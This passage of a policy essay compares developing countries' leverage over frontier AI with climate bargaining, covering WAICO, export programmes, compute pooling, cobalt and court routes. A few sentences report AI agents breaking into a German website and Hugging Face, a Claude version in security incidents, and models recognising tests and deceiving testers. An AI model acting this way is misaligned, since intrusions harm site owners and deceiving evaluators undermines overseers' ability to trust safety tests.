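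The fullest list of WAICO's first 37 members is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's population, which seems high. They have about 3.3 billion people, roughly two fifths of the world total, and China accounts for more than 40% of those.

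The list overlaps only partly with the climate groups. Ten of the 43 least developed countries are on it, but only two of the 39 AOSIS members, Cuba and Dominica. About 29 ordinary members of the G77 signed, a little over a fifth of the group.

The organisation has a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can admit observers and create working groups, and any state can apply to join. According to *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), a column in the newspaper Kommersant by Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on BRICS, each member has one vote, and the Council decides by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. The organisation's work covers only civilian uses of AI.

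On paper, those rules are quite good for small states. If all 38 members vote, a decision needs 26 votes, so any 13 members can block it. The 13 African members could block a proposal from China if they voted together. China has no veto, and 26 other members could outvote it.

But the Council controls only the organisation. It cannot tell a Chinese company to delay a model or oblige Beijing to report an incident, so a member could win every vote in Shanghai without affecting how anyone develops frontier AI. The votes matter more for standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. A country that builds its public services to one set of standards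 may find it expensive to change supplier later.

The organisation was still being set up at the end of the year. China was the first member to ratify the agreement. Its legislature did so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, as the broadcaster Vesti reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

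The benefits so far are mainly promises. Members are to cooperate on training, joint research and access to AI services, and the organisation is to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping also pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. That is 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each G77 country. That many trained officials could make a real difference to a ministry that has none, but they would not give a country an AI industry.

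People also disagree about what the organisation is for. Xi described it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to People's Daily Online's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, credits it with strengthening the Global South's voice. Imran Khalid, a Pakistani columnist, wrote approvingly of access to computing power under national control in *Global South Pushes Digital Sovereignty via WAICO* (2026). China Economic Review, drawing on the Chinese magazine Caixin, described it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. But China says the organisation will support the UN, and Guterres attended the signing. Sytnik asks whether it will turn the Global South's numbers into technological strength or simply extend Chinese influence.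 SESEC compares it with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of lending and construction abroad, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

### Did the signatories sell out?

We can test the founding agreement for co-optation, as earlier, by asking whether members would have taken the same position without a private benefit.

Pakistan, Kenya and the other signatories knew they needed technology before China offered it. The African Union adopted its strategy, which demands skills and infrastructure, a year before Li proposed the organisation.

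The known benefits are also not limited to members. Xi promised the training places to developing countries in general, and nothing published ties them to membership. CCTV News reported that members remain free to work with third parties and that joining will not place unnecessary limits on their AI development. Governments may have received private bilateral promises, but no evidence of any has emerged.

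Approval is less reassuring because each government signed for itself, and neither the G77 nor the African Union negotiated the terms for its members. However, the governments signed openly, and the agreement is subject to domestic approval.

The most important question is whether the common demand survived. Two months after the signing, three founders, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, joined the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for mandatory testing before release. Two of the 29 or so G77 members in the organisation signed that appeal at its launch, compared with three of the hundred or so outside it. These numbers are far too small to show that membership encourages support for testing, but there is no sign in them that it silenced anyone. Pakistan's foreign minister, who signed in Shanghai, later told the Security Council that humans must control the pace of AI.

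So far this looks like a shared interest in access rather than co-optation. That could change if China made training or computing power depend on UN votes, or if members stopped supporting rules that would constrain Chinese developers. The Global Dialogue in May 2027 will be an early chance to see whether they do.

### China's other group, and the American and Indian offers

China also works through a looser kind of grouping. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, and that December China and Zambia launched a "group of friends" at the UN to promote this goal. Groups of this kind are informal caucuses with no votes or binding commitments. Diplomats use them to exchange ideas and prepare common wording, and a poor country can join without ratifying anything. China again sets much of the agenda, although Zambia, a least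 developed country, is co-chair.

The United States sells AI products instead of offering membership in a group. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The government can support these packages with loans and guarantees. The program's aims include worldwide adoption of American standards and less reliance on technology from rival powers.

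A buyer may get better technology this way than from China, and get it sooner. But it is a customer, with no council seat or vote. It can negotiate over price and service, but the US government still controls export licences. If relations worsen, the buyer may have spent heavily on a system that needs American chips and updates.

India has less to sell and asks for less in return. At its February 2026 summit, governments endorsed a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of applications that other countries could copy. India has some credibility here because its engineers developed MOSIP, free identity software that Ethiopia, Morocco, the Philippines and Togo have adopted. A government can adapt such software and run it on its own machines without anyone's permission. But India doesn't offer frontier models of its own.

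### Pooling among middle powers

Countries that are neither superpowers nor poor could also share the cost of computing power and researchers. In a speech in Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to act together. He wanted Canada to work with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between the great powers and the largest technology companies. The Paris declaration of November, with its common tests and shared tools, is a modest step in that direction, but nobody has yet built a joint frontier laboratory.

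Whether poorer states would have a place depends on how the partners divide the costs and votes. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is the usual model. Its full members pay according to national income and have one vote each. Associate members, which include India and Pakistan, pay at least a tenth of what full membership would cost them and have no vote on the council.

Suppose Canada, France, the Netherlands, Norway and Finland, with a combined national income of about $7.5 trillion, set up a laboratory costing $10 billion a year, and Kenya, with about $130 billion, wanted to join on CERN's terms:

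Kenya's full share = $10 billion × 130 ÷ (7,500 + 130) ≈ $170 million a year

An associate would have to pay at least about $17 million. Kenya might manage that, but it would get access without a vote on how the laboratory used its machines or when it released a model. Least developed countries would struggle to pay that much. The partners could reserve free computing time for them, as the UN climate funds reserve money, or give the group a seat on the board.

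A laboratory in Paris or Toronto would also attract some of Nairobi's best engineers, and many would not return. The regional chip pools proposed in Bridgetown would prevent some of this loss by putting the machines closer to the people who need them. The pools would be far too small to train a frontier model, but large enough to test one in local languages or adapt an open one.

### Patrons and the bargaining power of a bloc

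Critics point out that patrons divide the groups described above. Seven of ASEAN's 11 members are among the first 37 members of China's organisation. Singapore, which is not among them, signed the declaration of the American-led Pax Silica in December 2025. Seven BRICS members belong to the Chinese organisation, while India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates do not. Even without a bribe, a government that has built its hospitals' systems around one supplier will hesitate to support a rule that supplier dislikes.

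The case for patrons is stronger than this suggests, because an offer from one power can improve a country's position against the others. In the earlier example, ten members got 35 between them from a deal worth 100, and would have had 10 without it. If four of them could fall back on a patron's offer worth 3 each instead of 1, the bloc would have 18 without a deal and get 39 with one. With an equal split, the six members without a patron would gain as much as the other four.

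A patron's offer helps the bloc only if the patron lets its clients go on negotiating with the other members. If it requires them to sign a separate text or vote with it, the offer becomes a way of splitting the bloc. The offer also helps much less when the patron is one of the powers the bloc wants to bind. Chinese models give a country an alternative to American ones in talks about price and access, but they are little help in talks about testing, where both powers would have to accept limits on their own companies.

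Poor countries can hardly refuse training and equipment while they wait for the South to unite, so a ban on accepting offers would fail. A bloc could more realistically ask its members to publish the terms they accept, and to refuse any that restrict their votes at the UN or stop them from using a rival's technology. The Chinese organisation, as CCTV described it, would meet the condition on rival technology. A buyer of an American package would have to check the contract.

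## How does bargaining over AI differ from bargaining over climate?

Even if the G77 or the African Union agreed on what to demand from the countries that build frontier AI, it would still need leverage over them. In the climate talks, weak states could withhold consensus, link issues, appeal to responsibility and science, and find richer allies. Some of these methods would work much less well in bargaining over AI, and one or two might work better.

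### Whose participation was needed?

Emissions figures do not support the claim, often made by people who recommend the climate blocs as a model, that the blocs had influence because a global problem needs every country to take part. The IPCC estimated that the least developed countries produced 3.3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2019, not counting land use, and small island developing states 0.6%. If all of them had stopped emitting, about 96% of emissions would have continued.

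The table compares these shares with where AI computing power is located, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The emissions figures for the United States and China are rounded estimates by Rhodium Group, an American research firm.

| | Greenhouse gas emissions, 2019 | Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
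| United States | About 11% | 75% |
| China | About 27% | 15% |
| All other countries | About 62% | 10% |
| Least developed countries | 3.3% | Part of the 10% |
| Small island developing states | 0.6% | Part of the 10% |

A few vulnerable states matter more than these figures suggest. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, has the world's second-largest rainforest, and the 3.3% figure excludes forests. But big emitters that cared only about limiting warming could have negotiated without most members of the LDC Group and AOSIS.

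Developing countries got paid when their participation was needed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, partly to financial help and technology transfer that made joining attractive. India and China had stayed out, and their future production of the chemicals could have cancelled out other countries' cuts. In 1990 governments agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs, and both then joined. The small islands could never make a similar threat in the climate talks.

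Small island states' power in climate talks came from procedure and legitimacy. The Paris Agreement could enter into force only when at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55% of emissions, had ratified it. Fifteen states did so on the day it opened for signature in April 2016, and 13 of them belonged to the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). The fifteen supplied more than a quarter of the parties needed but less than a tenth of 1% of emissions. The Australian magazine Inside Story made the case for legitimacy during the Baku conference, treating vulnerable countries' place in the decisions as a matter of justice.

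The more important difference for AI is how much a deal between the United States and China would cover. A climate deal between them would leave out about three fifths of emissions, so they have good reason to want others to join. An AI deal would cover nine tenths of the computing power in the largest known clusters. Frontier AI is therefore closer to the case in the earlier bargaining example where the powerful states could do better on their own, and the bloc's share fell from 35 to 12.5.

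The compute figures are only a rough guide. They cover where machines are but not who uses them, and they leave out undisclosed clusters and the smaller machines that can run many existing models.

### Nothing to block

On the last night of a COP, a large group of objectors can hold up results on many subjects at once. Countries cannot do this in AI talks, because no treaty with a consensus rule covers them. The co-chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue write their own summary, and separate bodies deal with testing, incident reports and chip exports, so linking issues is much harder.

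Bella Wilkinson, a researcher at the think tank Chatham House, told a panel at the New Delhi summit that global consensus on governing AI was "a no-go" in the current political climate. In the transcript published in Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026), she suggests that small coalitions should develop a credible approach, find a government to champion it and then expand it through multilateral bodies. In the climate process, by contrast, nearly every government agreed on the 1992 convention, and smaller alliances such as the High Ambition Coalition formed inside it. If a small coalition writes the AI rules first, a poor country may have to accept them as written or stay out.

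A consensus rule would also have drawbacks. Chatham House has warned that the UN's search for consensus could reduce an AI agreement to the lowest common denominator. The United States accepts voluntary coordination on AI but refuses binding global rules, according to the Arab News commentary *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, so it would probably use a veto at least as freely as Saudi Arabia has in the climate talks. Without a consensus rule, neither a bloc on AI nor its opponents have a veto, but the bloc can still win votes in the General Assembly, where a majority is enough.

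Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) proposes a treaty-based organisation that could set binding safety standards, and argues that equal votes in its main assembly would give Global South states institutional leverage. Those votes would matter only if the United States and China joined, and neither has an obvious reason to join a body that could outvote it on its leading industry.

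Climate bargaining is itself moving away from consensus. The Lowy Institute's *Climate diplomacy has moved beyond the days of a single grand bargain* describes how India used a trade agreement with the European Union to soften the effect of Europe's carbon border charge, a levy on imports based on the emissions from making them. India reportedly won a €500 million fund and a promise of any flexibility that Europe later gives other partners. Smaller states often have little choice but to comply, and they would be in much the same position if access to large markets came to depend on AI standards.

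### A few companies in two countries

According to the Scientific Panel, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Private companies produced 91% of all these models. Companies therefore make most decisions about safeguards and release.

Alliances with richer states are weaker in bargaining over AI than over climate. In the climate talks, the European Union could offer to cut its own emissions. Most governments that signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for mandatory testing have no frontier developer to restrain. They can add legitimacy, expertise and a large market, but they cannot make promises on behalf of OpenAI or Alibaba. The Netherlands is a partial exception, because a Dutch company, ASML, dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

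In AI talks, the bloc also has a less suitable counterpart to bargain with. Under the climate convention, each government reports its country's emissions and answers for them, but no government has accepted a similar duty for everything its AI companies do.

On the other hand, having few developers makes rules easier to check. A limit on frontier training would have to bind a few companies with huge data centres, whereas emissions come from power stations, farms and vehicles in every country. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists a greater diversity of actors as one reason why AI is harder to govern than climate. This applies to the people who use and adapt AI, but much less to those who train the largest models.

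Poor countries' participation matters more once a developer publishes a model's weights, because criminals can then run a copy almost anywhere. Stopping them would require help from police and network operators in those countries, whereas limiting warming never depended on small islands' emissions cuts. Withholding that help would be a strange threat, since a government that tolerated such criminals would endanger its own banks and hospitals first. But the need for it gives rich countries a selfish reason to pay for incident response in poor ones.

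### Blame without an emissions record

Vulnerable states could calculate how little they had contributed to climate change. By the IPCC's estimate, the least developed countries produced less than 0.4% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and small island developing states produced 0.5%. The International Court of Justice found that scientists can determine each state's total contribution to emissions, past and present, according to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

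AI has no equivalent of the emissions record. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and the damage continues for centuries. The harm from an hour of computing depends on its use, which may be developing a vaccine or committing fraud. A bloc could replace emissions with compute in the insurance formula that AOSIS proposed in 1991, and the United States would then owe 75% of the half of the bill based on compute. But compute measures capacity, and nobody could show that harm rises in proportion to it.

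Blame is hardest to assign when harm is widespread and gradual. The Scientific Panel cites a fall of roughly 15% in the relative employment of young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, but also Danish data showing almost no effect on work or wages. Because the same technology had different results in different countries, a government whose country lost jobs would struggle to show how much of the loss a foreign developer caused and how much its own institutions did.

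A single incident may be easier to trace to a responsible party in AI than in climate. Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) lists several AI incidents from 2026, including one in which a group of OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a message board for other agents. Anthropic reported in September that an early version of its Claude model had been involved in a fourth security incident, after earlier hacks of three companies. These events can be linked to a developer without the modelling that climate attribution requires. But victims still need the developer or an investigator to come forward. The German incident happened in the spring and became public only in September.

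Developing countries therefore largely lose the claim of historical responsibility when they bargain over AI, but they can still make claims over particular incidents and argue that those with more power should carry heavier duties. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, an essay on the politics of AI governance, calls for "common but differentiated responsibilities" on AI partly because the industry has taken data, labour and natural resources from the South. That is a claim about who profited, and critics will dispute how much was taken. A claim based on capacity would be easier to defend, and the United States accepted one in the 1992 climate convention after refusing one based on blame.

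### A benefit that others can withhold

The climate blocs mainly wanted big emitters to emit less, whereas most developing countries want more AI, sooner and more cheaply. A bloc that walks out of AI talks may delay something its own members want. That risk weakens its threat to leave and its unity behind any demand that the leading companies slow down.

AI is also excludable, which means its suppliers can deny it to countries that have not paid or agreed to their terms. A stable climate is not excludable. If the big emitters stopped warming at 1.5°C, Tuvalu would benefit whatever position it had taken at Copenhagen. By contrast, the owner of a closed model can cut off a customer within minutes, and the Scientific Panel warns of the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support".

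The bargaining formula shows what this could cost. In the earlier example, the bloc would have 10 without a deal and won 35. Suppose the powerful states could credibly threaten to cut off any group that refused, so that the bloc's members would be left with nothing:

bloc's result = ½ × (100 + 0 − 40) = 30

If the powerful states could reach 85 without the bloc, the bloc's share would fall from 12.5 to 7.5. The suppliers can gain from the threat without carrying it out. They could also use access to reward governments that break with the bloc, which would make it easier to split.

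Protection from the worst AI accidents resembles a stable climate. If American and Chinese companies prevented a system from escaping human control, people in Tuvalu would be safer whether or not their government had signed anything. Access to AI resembles climate finance, which the United States withheld from Bolivia and Ecuador after they stayed out of the Copenhagen Accord. A bloc that negotiates over safety and access together can therefore hurt itself, because the other side can threaten to withhold access whenever the bloc presses too hard on safety.

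The threat to cut off access also has limits, because countries can turn to a rival supplier and a developer cannot revoke a model whose weights a country already holds. But the Scientific Panel expects national security concerns to keep the strongest models out of reach, so the alternatives may always be somewhat weaker.

Powerful states can also retaliate outside AI. Bot Populi links American tariffs on Brazil in 2025 to Brazil's efforts to regulate American social media companies and to its public payment system. President Trump also cited the prosecution of his ally Jair Bolsonaro, so the evidence is mixed, but a government considering strict rules for American AI companies still has reason to consider the risk of retaliation.

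### Months against decades

Persistence was among the climate blocs' greatest strengths. AOSIS needed seven years to get its proposed 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement, and 31 years to get from proposing an insurance pool to winning a loss and damage fund. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* warns the organisers of AI summits that governments took 21 COPs to agree on the Paris text. The blocs' demands kept their meaning throughout, because a degree of warming was the same in 2015 as in 2008.

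AI changes much faster. The Scientific Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The ICJ took nearly 28 months to answer the General Assembly's question on climate. If the trend held for that long, the tasks would become between 16 and 128 times longer:

growth over 28 months = 2^(28 ÷ 7) to 2^(28 ÷ 4) = 16 to 128

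A bloc that spent seven years winning a limit on one kind of AI model might find that nobody used that kind of model any more. Persistence is therefore less valuable than in climate talks, and drafting early is riskier, because a text can be out of date before governments adopt it. Pooling experts still helps, but the experts need to keep learning. Chatham House finds that the UN also lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that spending cuts have made this worse.

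Some demands would last longer than others. A duty to report incidents, test models in local languages or let a government switch a service off can apply to future AI systems, while a threshold set in computing operations needs constant revision. Technical bodies can also update details without a new treaty. Völkerrechtsblog gives the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which issues standards that governments may depart from if they notify it.

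Speed can also help a weak state that is prepared. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the Security Council discussed frontier AI about two months later. Calls for a loss and damage fund had gone unmet for decades before Pakistan's floods helped them succeed. AI incidents may create such openings more often, but they will mostly benefit governments that already have a text to propose.

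### A young scientific panel

AOSIS gained much of its authority by basing its demands on the IPCC's work. The ICJ later treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science on climate change. The Scientific Panel on AI has had less than a year to build a similar reputation.

| | IPCC | Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1988 | Members appointed in February 2026 |
| Reports by December 2026 | Six full assessments, the first in 1990 | One preliminary report |
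| Authors | Hundreds of scientists for each assessment | 40 members |
| Governments' part | Approve each summary line by line | Appoint the members, but do not approve the text |
| Evidence | Published research, much of it based on public measurements | Published research, much of it dependent on what companies disclose |

The difference in age between the IPCC and the Scientific Panel on AI matters less than it seems. AOSIS gained its early influence between 1990 and 1997, when the IPCC had finished only one or two assessments. The Scientific Panel published its first report five months after its appointment, whereas the IPCC took two years, and it plans to update the report during the year.

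The Scientific Panel is independent of governments, so they cannot keep findings out of its report as they kept a line at 1.5°C out of an IPCC chart at Yokohama in 2014. But this independence also makes the report easier for governments to dispute. A government that has approved an IPCC summary finds it hard to dispute the findings later. Governments have made no such commitment to the AI report, and even its authors endorse it only as a broad consensus.

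The bigger obstacle is getting good evidence. Anyone can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and officials mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The Scientific Panel adds that models may recognise when they are being tested and can deceive their testers. It also says that by the time governments have good evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act on it.

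AI also lacks a number like 1.5°C that a whole bloc could rally around. Tests of ability become useless once models score almost perfectly on them, and no single scale measures danger. All this weakens the alliance with science but does not end it. Seventeen of the Scientific Panel's 40 members come from G77 countries other than China, including four from least developed countries and three from AOSIS members. They serve as individuals, but they are likely to know what is missing from research done mostly in rich, English-speaking countries.

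A bloc could also commission its own studies, as AOSIS did from the Potsdam Institute in 2008. Researchers need only the access any customer has to test how safely a chatbot answers medical questions in Hausa or Haitian Creole, but they would need much more help from AI companies to study whether a new model might escape control.

### What the two problems share

The moral case for giving developing countries a voice carries over from climate to AI better than most of the blocs' tactics do. In both fields, decisions made in one country can harm people in others, and some of those people are much less able to protect themselves. The Scientific Panel considers the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI because it has less capacity to limit the damage. Safeguards may also fail to match local conditions. The panel's example is a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money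 and a local language.

The companies that gain most from AI have more say over its rules than oil companies have over climate rules. Oil companies lobby governments over emissions targets, while AI companies decide for themselves how dangerous a system can be and still be released, and no outside body routinely checks their judgement. Developing countries can object to this without proving who caused any particular harm.

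*Governing the Unprecedented*, an essay on climate lessons for AI safety, adds tipping points and irreversible change to the similarities between AI and climate change. These parallels help in deciding how much caution to take, but scientists have not measured a tipping point for AI, as they have tried to do for ice sheets. Appeals to fairness rest on firmer evidence, but they still need an audience that cares about its reputation. The European, Canadian and Kenyan signatories of the autumn's appeals are more likely to care than the Trump administration.

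### Could a court rule on AI harm?

Developing countries could take AI to the ICJ, as Vanuatu did with climate, because a majority of the General Assembly can send the court a question and neither Washington nor Beijing can veto it. No government appears to have proposed this by December 2026. This route relies on numbers and legitimacy, the sources of influence that a bloc loses least when it bargains over AI instead of climate.

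Two findings in the climate opinion would help with AI, where private companies make the decisions and the worst harm has yet to happen. Some states had argued that they could not be responsible for emissions by private companies. The court found that a state must regulate private actors with due diligence, meaning the care that can reasonably be expected of it, and can be responsible for failing to do so. It also found that a state can break international law before its conduct has caused any damage.

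The court also addressed uncertain risks. According to a Völkerrechtsblog analysis of the opinion, the judges agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state breaches its duty of due diligence if it ignores plausible signs of serious danger. The required level of care rises with the likelihood and severity of the harm.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They say nobody knows how likely extinction is, but most experts put the chance above zero. They argue that this calls for action under the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. They regard this principle as part of general international law, and combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which obliges states to protect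 people as well as not to kill them.

The argument depends on how much legal force the precautionary principle has, and the paper acknowledges that lawyers dispute the principle's exact scope. The ICJ used it in the climate case as a guide to how much care other duties require. That supports precaution as a standard of conduct more than it supports a separate duty to regulate AI.

An AI case would have other weaknesses. The climate judges could draw on treaties that nearly every state had joined, and on a well-established duty to prevent serious harm to the environment. AI has no comparable treaty, since the Council of Europe's convention has few parties and does not deal with extinction. The court also held that every state has a legal interest in protecting shared resources such as the atmosphere. A computer network in Canberra or Bridgetown is not a shared resource in that sense, so perhaps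 only the injured state could bring a claim.

After a cross-border hack, lawyers might rely on the duty to respect other states' sovereignty. Van Benthem writes that a state can breach this duty by infringing another state's territory or by interfering with functions that belong to its government. She notes that states still dispute whether the duty is a binding rule in its own right, and that it is unclear whether a breach requires intent. An AI agent that broke into a health database without instructions would raise both questions. Because the duty falls on states, the victim would have to show that the developer's government had failed to supervise it.

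Asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI could backfire. When the General Assembly asked about nuclear weapons in the 1990s, the judges split evenly on the central point and said they could not decide whether using them would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence. A similar answer on AI would help the governments that oppose regulation. Even a strong opinion may change little at first. *What Impact for the ICJ's Ambitious Climate Case* (Tabak, 2026) found limited policy progress nine months after the court's climate opinion.

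A regional court would be easier to reach than the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Le Moli (2026) points out in *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability* that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights issued its climate opinion a few weeks before the ICJ did, and that the two opinions have much the same legal core. Any member of the Organization of American States can ask the Inter-American Court to interpret the regional human rights convention without first winning a vote. Barbados could therefore ask on its own what governments must do to protect people from AI systems run by foreign companies. The answer would carry most weight in Latin America and the Caribbean, and the United States has never ratified the convention.

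The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, have suggested that the General Assembly ask the International Law Commission, a body of 34 lawyers elected by the Assembly, to draft a treaty creating an AI safety agency. The treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The commission is also working on due diligence, which matters for AI whether or not anyone asks for a treaty. The United Nations' *Programme of work* lists a debate on the subject in the week of 29 June 2026. If the commission sets out how closely a state must supervise private activity that could harm other countries, a small state with a hacked bank would have a clearer standard to cite.

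## What leverage do developing countries have over frontier AI?

A state has leverage over frontier AI if it can withhold something that AI companies, or the governments behind them, would miss. That leverage is stronger when few others can supply the thing, buyers can't easily do without it, they feel the loss quickly, and the state loses little by withholding it. Arab oil exporters met most of these conditions in 1973, when their embargo and production cuts helped quadruple the price of oil within months.

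### Cobalt

Some figures support the link African ministers made between AI and minerals at the UN in September. The British bank Barclays found that a few developing and emerging countries supply over 60% of the most critical raw minerals for AI hardware, according to Axios' *AI development's other challenge besides power* (2025). The Democratic Republic of Congo has the strongest position in any one of these minerals. It mined 73% of the world's cobalt in 2025, while second-place Indonesia mined 14%, according to the US Geological Survey summary *Cobalt* (Ewing, 2026).

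Congo has also used that position. By early 2025 the price of cobalt hydroxide, the partly processed form it mainly exports, had fallen to about $5.60 a pound, at or below the cost of production. On 22 February the government banned all cobalt exports. In October it replaced the ban with quotas of 18,125 tonnes for the rest of the year and up to 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027. The Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026) records that the hydroxide price rose 328% over the year, from $5.90 to $25.25, and attributes the rise almost entirely to the restrictions.

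The cobalt price peaked in April 2026 and had almost halved by November (MiningMX, *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse*, 2026). Congo suspended exports again on 30 November, with no end date (Voltgrid News, *Congo Cobalt Export Suspension Starts Nov. 30; AP Cites 75% of Supply*, 2026). Its regulator plans to review the decision after four months.

In the first nine months of 2026 Congo exported 61,441 tonnes, about 42% of the volume in the same period of 2024. Its earnings, compared with selling the old volume at the price of early 2025, would be:

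at the end-2025 price: 0.42 × 4.3 ≈ 1.8

at half that price: 0.42 × 2.15 ≈ 0.9

The restrictions were therefore profitable while the cobalt price stayed high and roughly broke even once it fell. Congo also still has the unsold cobalt and could export it later. In April the presidency expected significant revenue from the policy, though Chinese mine operators were pressing it to relent, according to Africa Intelligence's *Kinshasa on verge of winning its bet on the cobalt market* (2026).

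Meanwhile, buyers had alternatives to Congolese cobalt. Indonesia raised its output by 29% in 2025 and supplied more to the world market that year than Congo did. Many battery makers had already stopped using cobalt, and by late 2025 cobalt-free batteries had 79% of the Chinese market, according to S&P Global. The ban was also slow to affect buyers, because Chinese refiners used their stocks for months and a cargo takes two to three months to reach China, as Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026) explains. Congo's position may still improve, since the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the quotas to widen the gap between cobalt supply and demand to over 25% by 2035.

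AI companies would be among the last to notice a shortage. The world used 276,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2025:

| Use | Tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicle batteries | 113,000 | 41% |
| Phones, laptops and other portable electronics | 93,000 | 34% |
| Superalloys, mainly for aircraft engines | 20,000 | 7% |
| Stationary storage batteries of every kind | 6,200 | 2% |

Some data centre backup batteries contain cobalt, according to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The Cobalt Institute gives no separate figure for these batteries, but their share is probably small, since all stationary storage uses only 2% of cobalt. AI chips need very little cobalt. The main metals in an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, are copper, iron, tin, silicon and nickel (*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026)). Data centres can also buy cobalt-free backup batteries.

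Even a very high price would hardly matter to an AI company. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economic study of the AI supply chain, gives the rule:

rise in a product's cost ≈ input's share of the cost × rise in the input's price

If cobalt made up 0.1% of the cost of a data centre, quadrupling its price would add 0.3% to the bill. Only a complete cut-off would hurt, and it would first hit Chinese companies, which refine 79% of the world's supply, then makers of cars and phones, and OpenAI much later.

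Congo has more urgent uses for its minerals too. In 2025 the United States brokered a peace deal between Congo and Rwanda, and sought better access to Congolese mines as part of the same effort. Fighting in eastern Congo continued. A government that needs foreign help against an armed rebellion is unlikely to use its strongest leverage to influence rules for testing AI models.

### Other minerals

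Losing access to other minerals would hurt AI companies more, but China controls their supply. According to Akimitsu, it produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in advanced circuits, and processes 90% of rare earths and 93% of graphite. Data centres could need up to 10% of today's gallium supply by 2030 (Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*). In 2024 China banned gallium exports to the United States, and the price outside China rose sharply.

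Akimitsu found that refining is more concentrated than mining, and that countries can change this by building refineries. In June 2026, Congo banned exports of copper and cobalt concentrates, which are barely processed ore, to force companies to process them in the country (Mining Weekly's *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says* (2026)). Refineries take years to build and need a great deal of electricity.

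Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis* that copper is the mineral AI needs in bulk, because most of the industry's mineral demand comes from power equipment rather than chips. But the IMF (2025) projects that data centres will account for only about 2% of world copper demand by 2030, and many countries mine copper. In the 1970s, Chile, Peru, Zambia and Zaire (now DR Congo) tried together to hold up the copper price by cutting production, but failed.

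### Sites, power and water

Lux Research's *Rare Earth Supply and Data Center Growth* concludes that local opposition and slow grid connections will delay data centres more than any mineral shortage. In the United States, a new power station typically waits about five years for a grid connection. A country with spare electricity and quick permitting can therefore offer AI companies a way to open data centres sooner. Southeast Asia is already doing so, and its data centres will double their electricity use by 2030, mostly in Singapore and Malaysia (Sustainability Online's *Data centres to account for 3% of global electricity consumption by 2030*).

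Developers can easily choose another site before construction starts, which weakens a host country's leverage. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, developers built them across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. The host's position improves after construction because nobody can move the building or its power lines, although the owner can still move the chips and the computing work.

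Hosting data centres also strains power and water supplies. Data centres use around 20% of Ireland's metered electricity (*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025)), and a similar share would be harder to supply in a poorer country with regular power cuts. Host countries can bargain over these burdens individually. In 2024 a Chilean court partly reversed a permit for a Google data centre in Santiago over its water use, and Google went back to redesign the cooling. A government could likewise ask for new power generation, or for a share of the computing time for its universities. If neighbouring countries agreed on minimum terms, companies would find it harder to play them off against one another.

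### Data and data workers

Developers have already copied most of the public web, so governments cannot withhold it now. Recordings and texts in Hausa or Haitian Creole are scarcer, but a company that cannot get them may simply serve those languages badly, and the harm would fall on their speakers.

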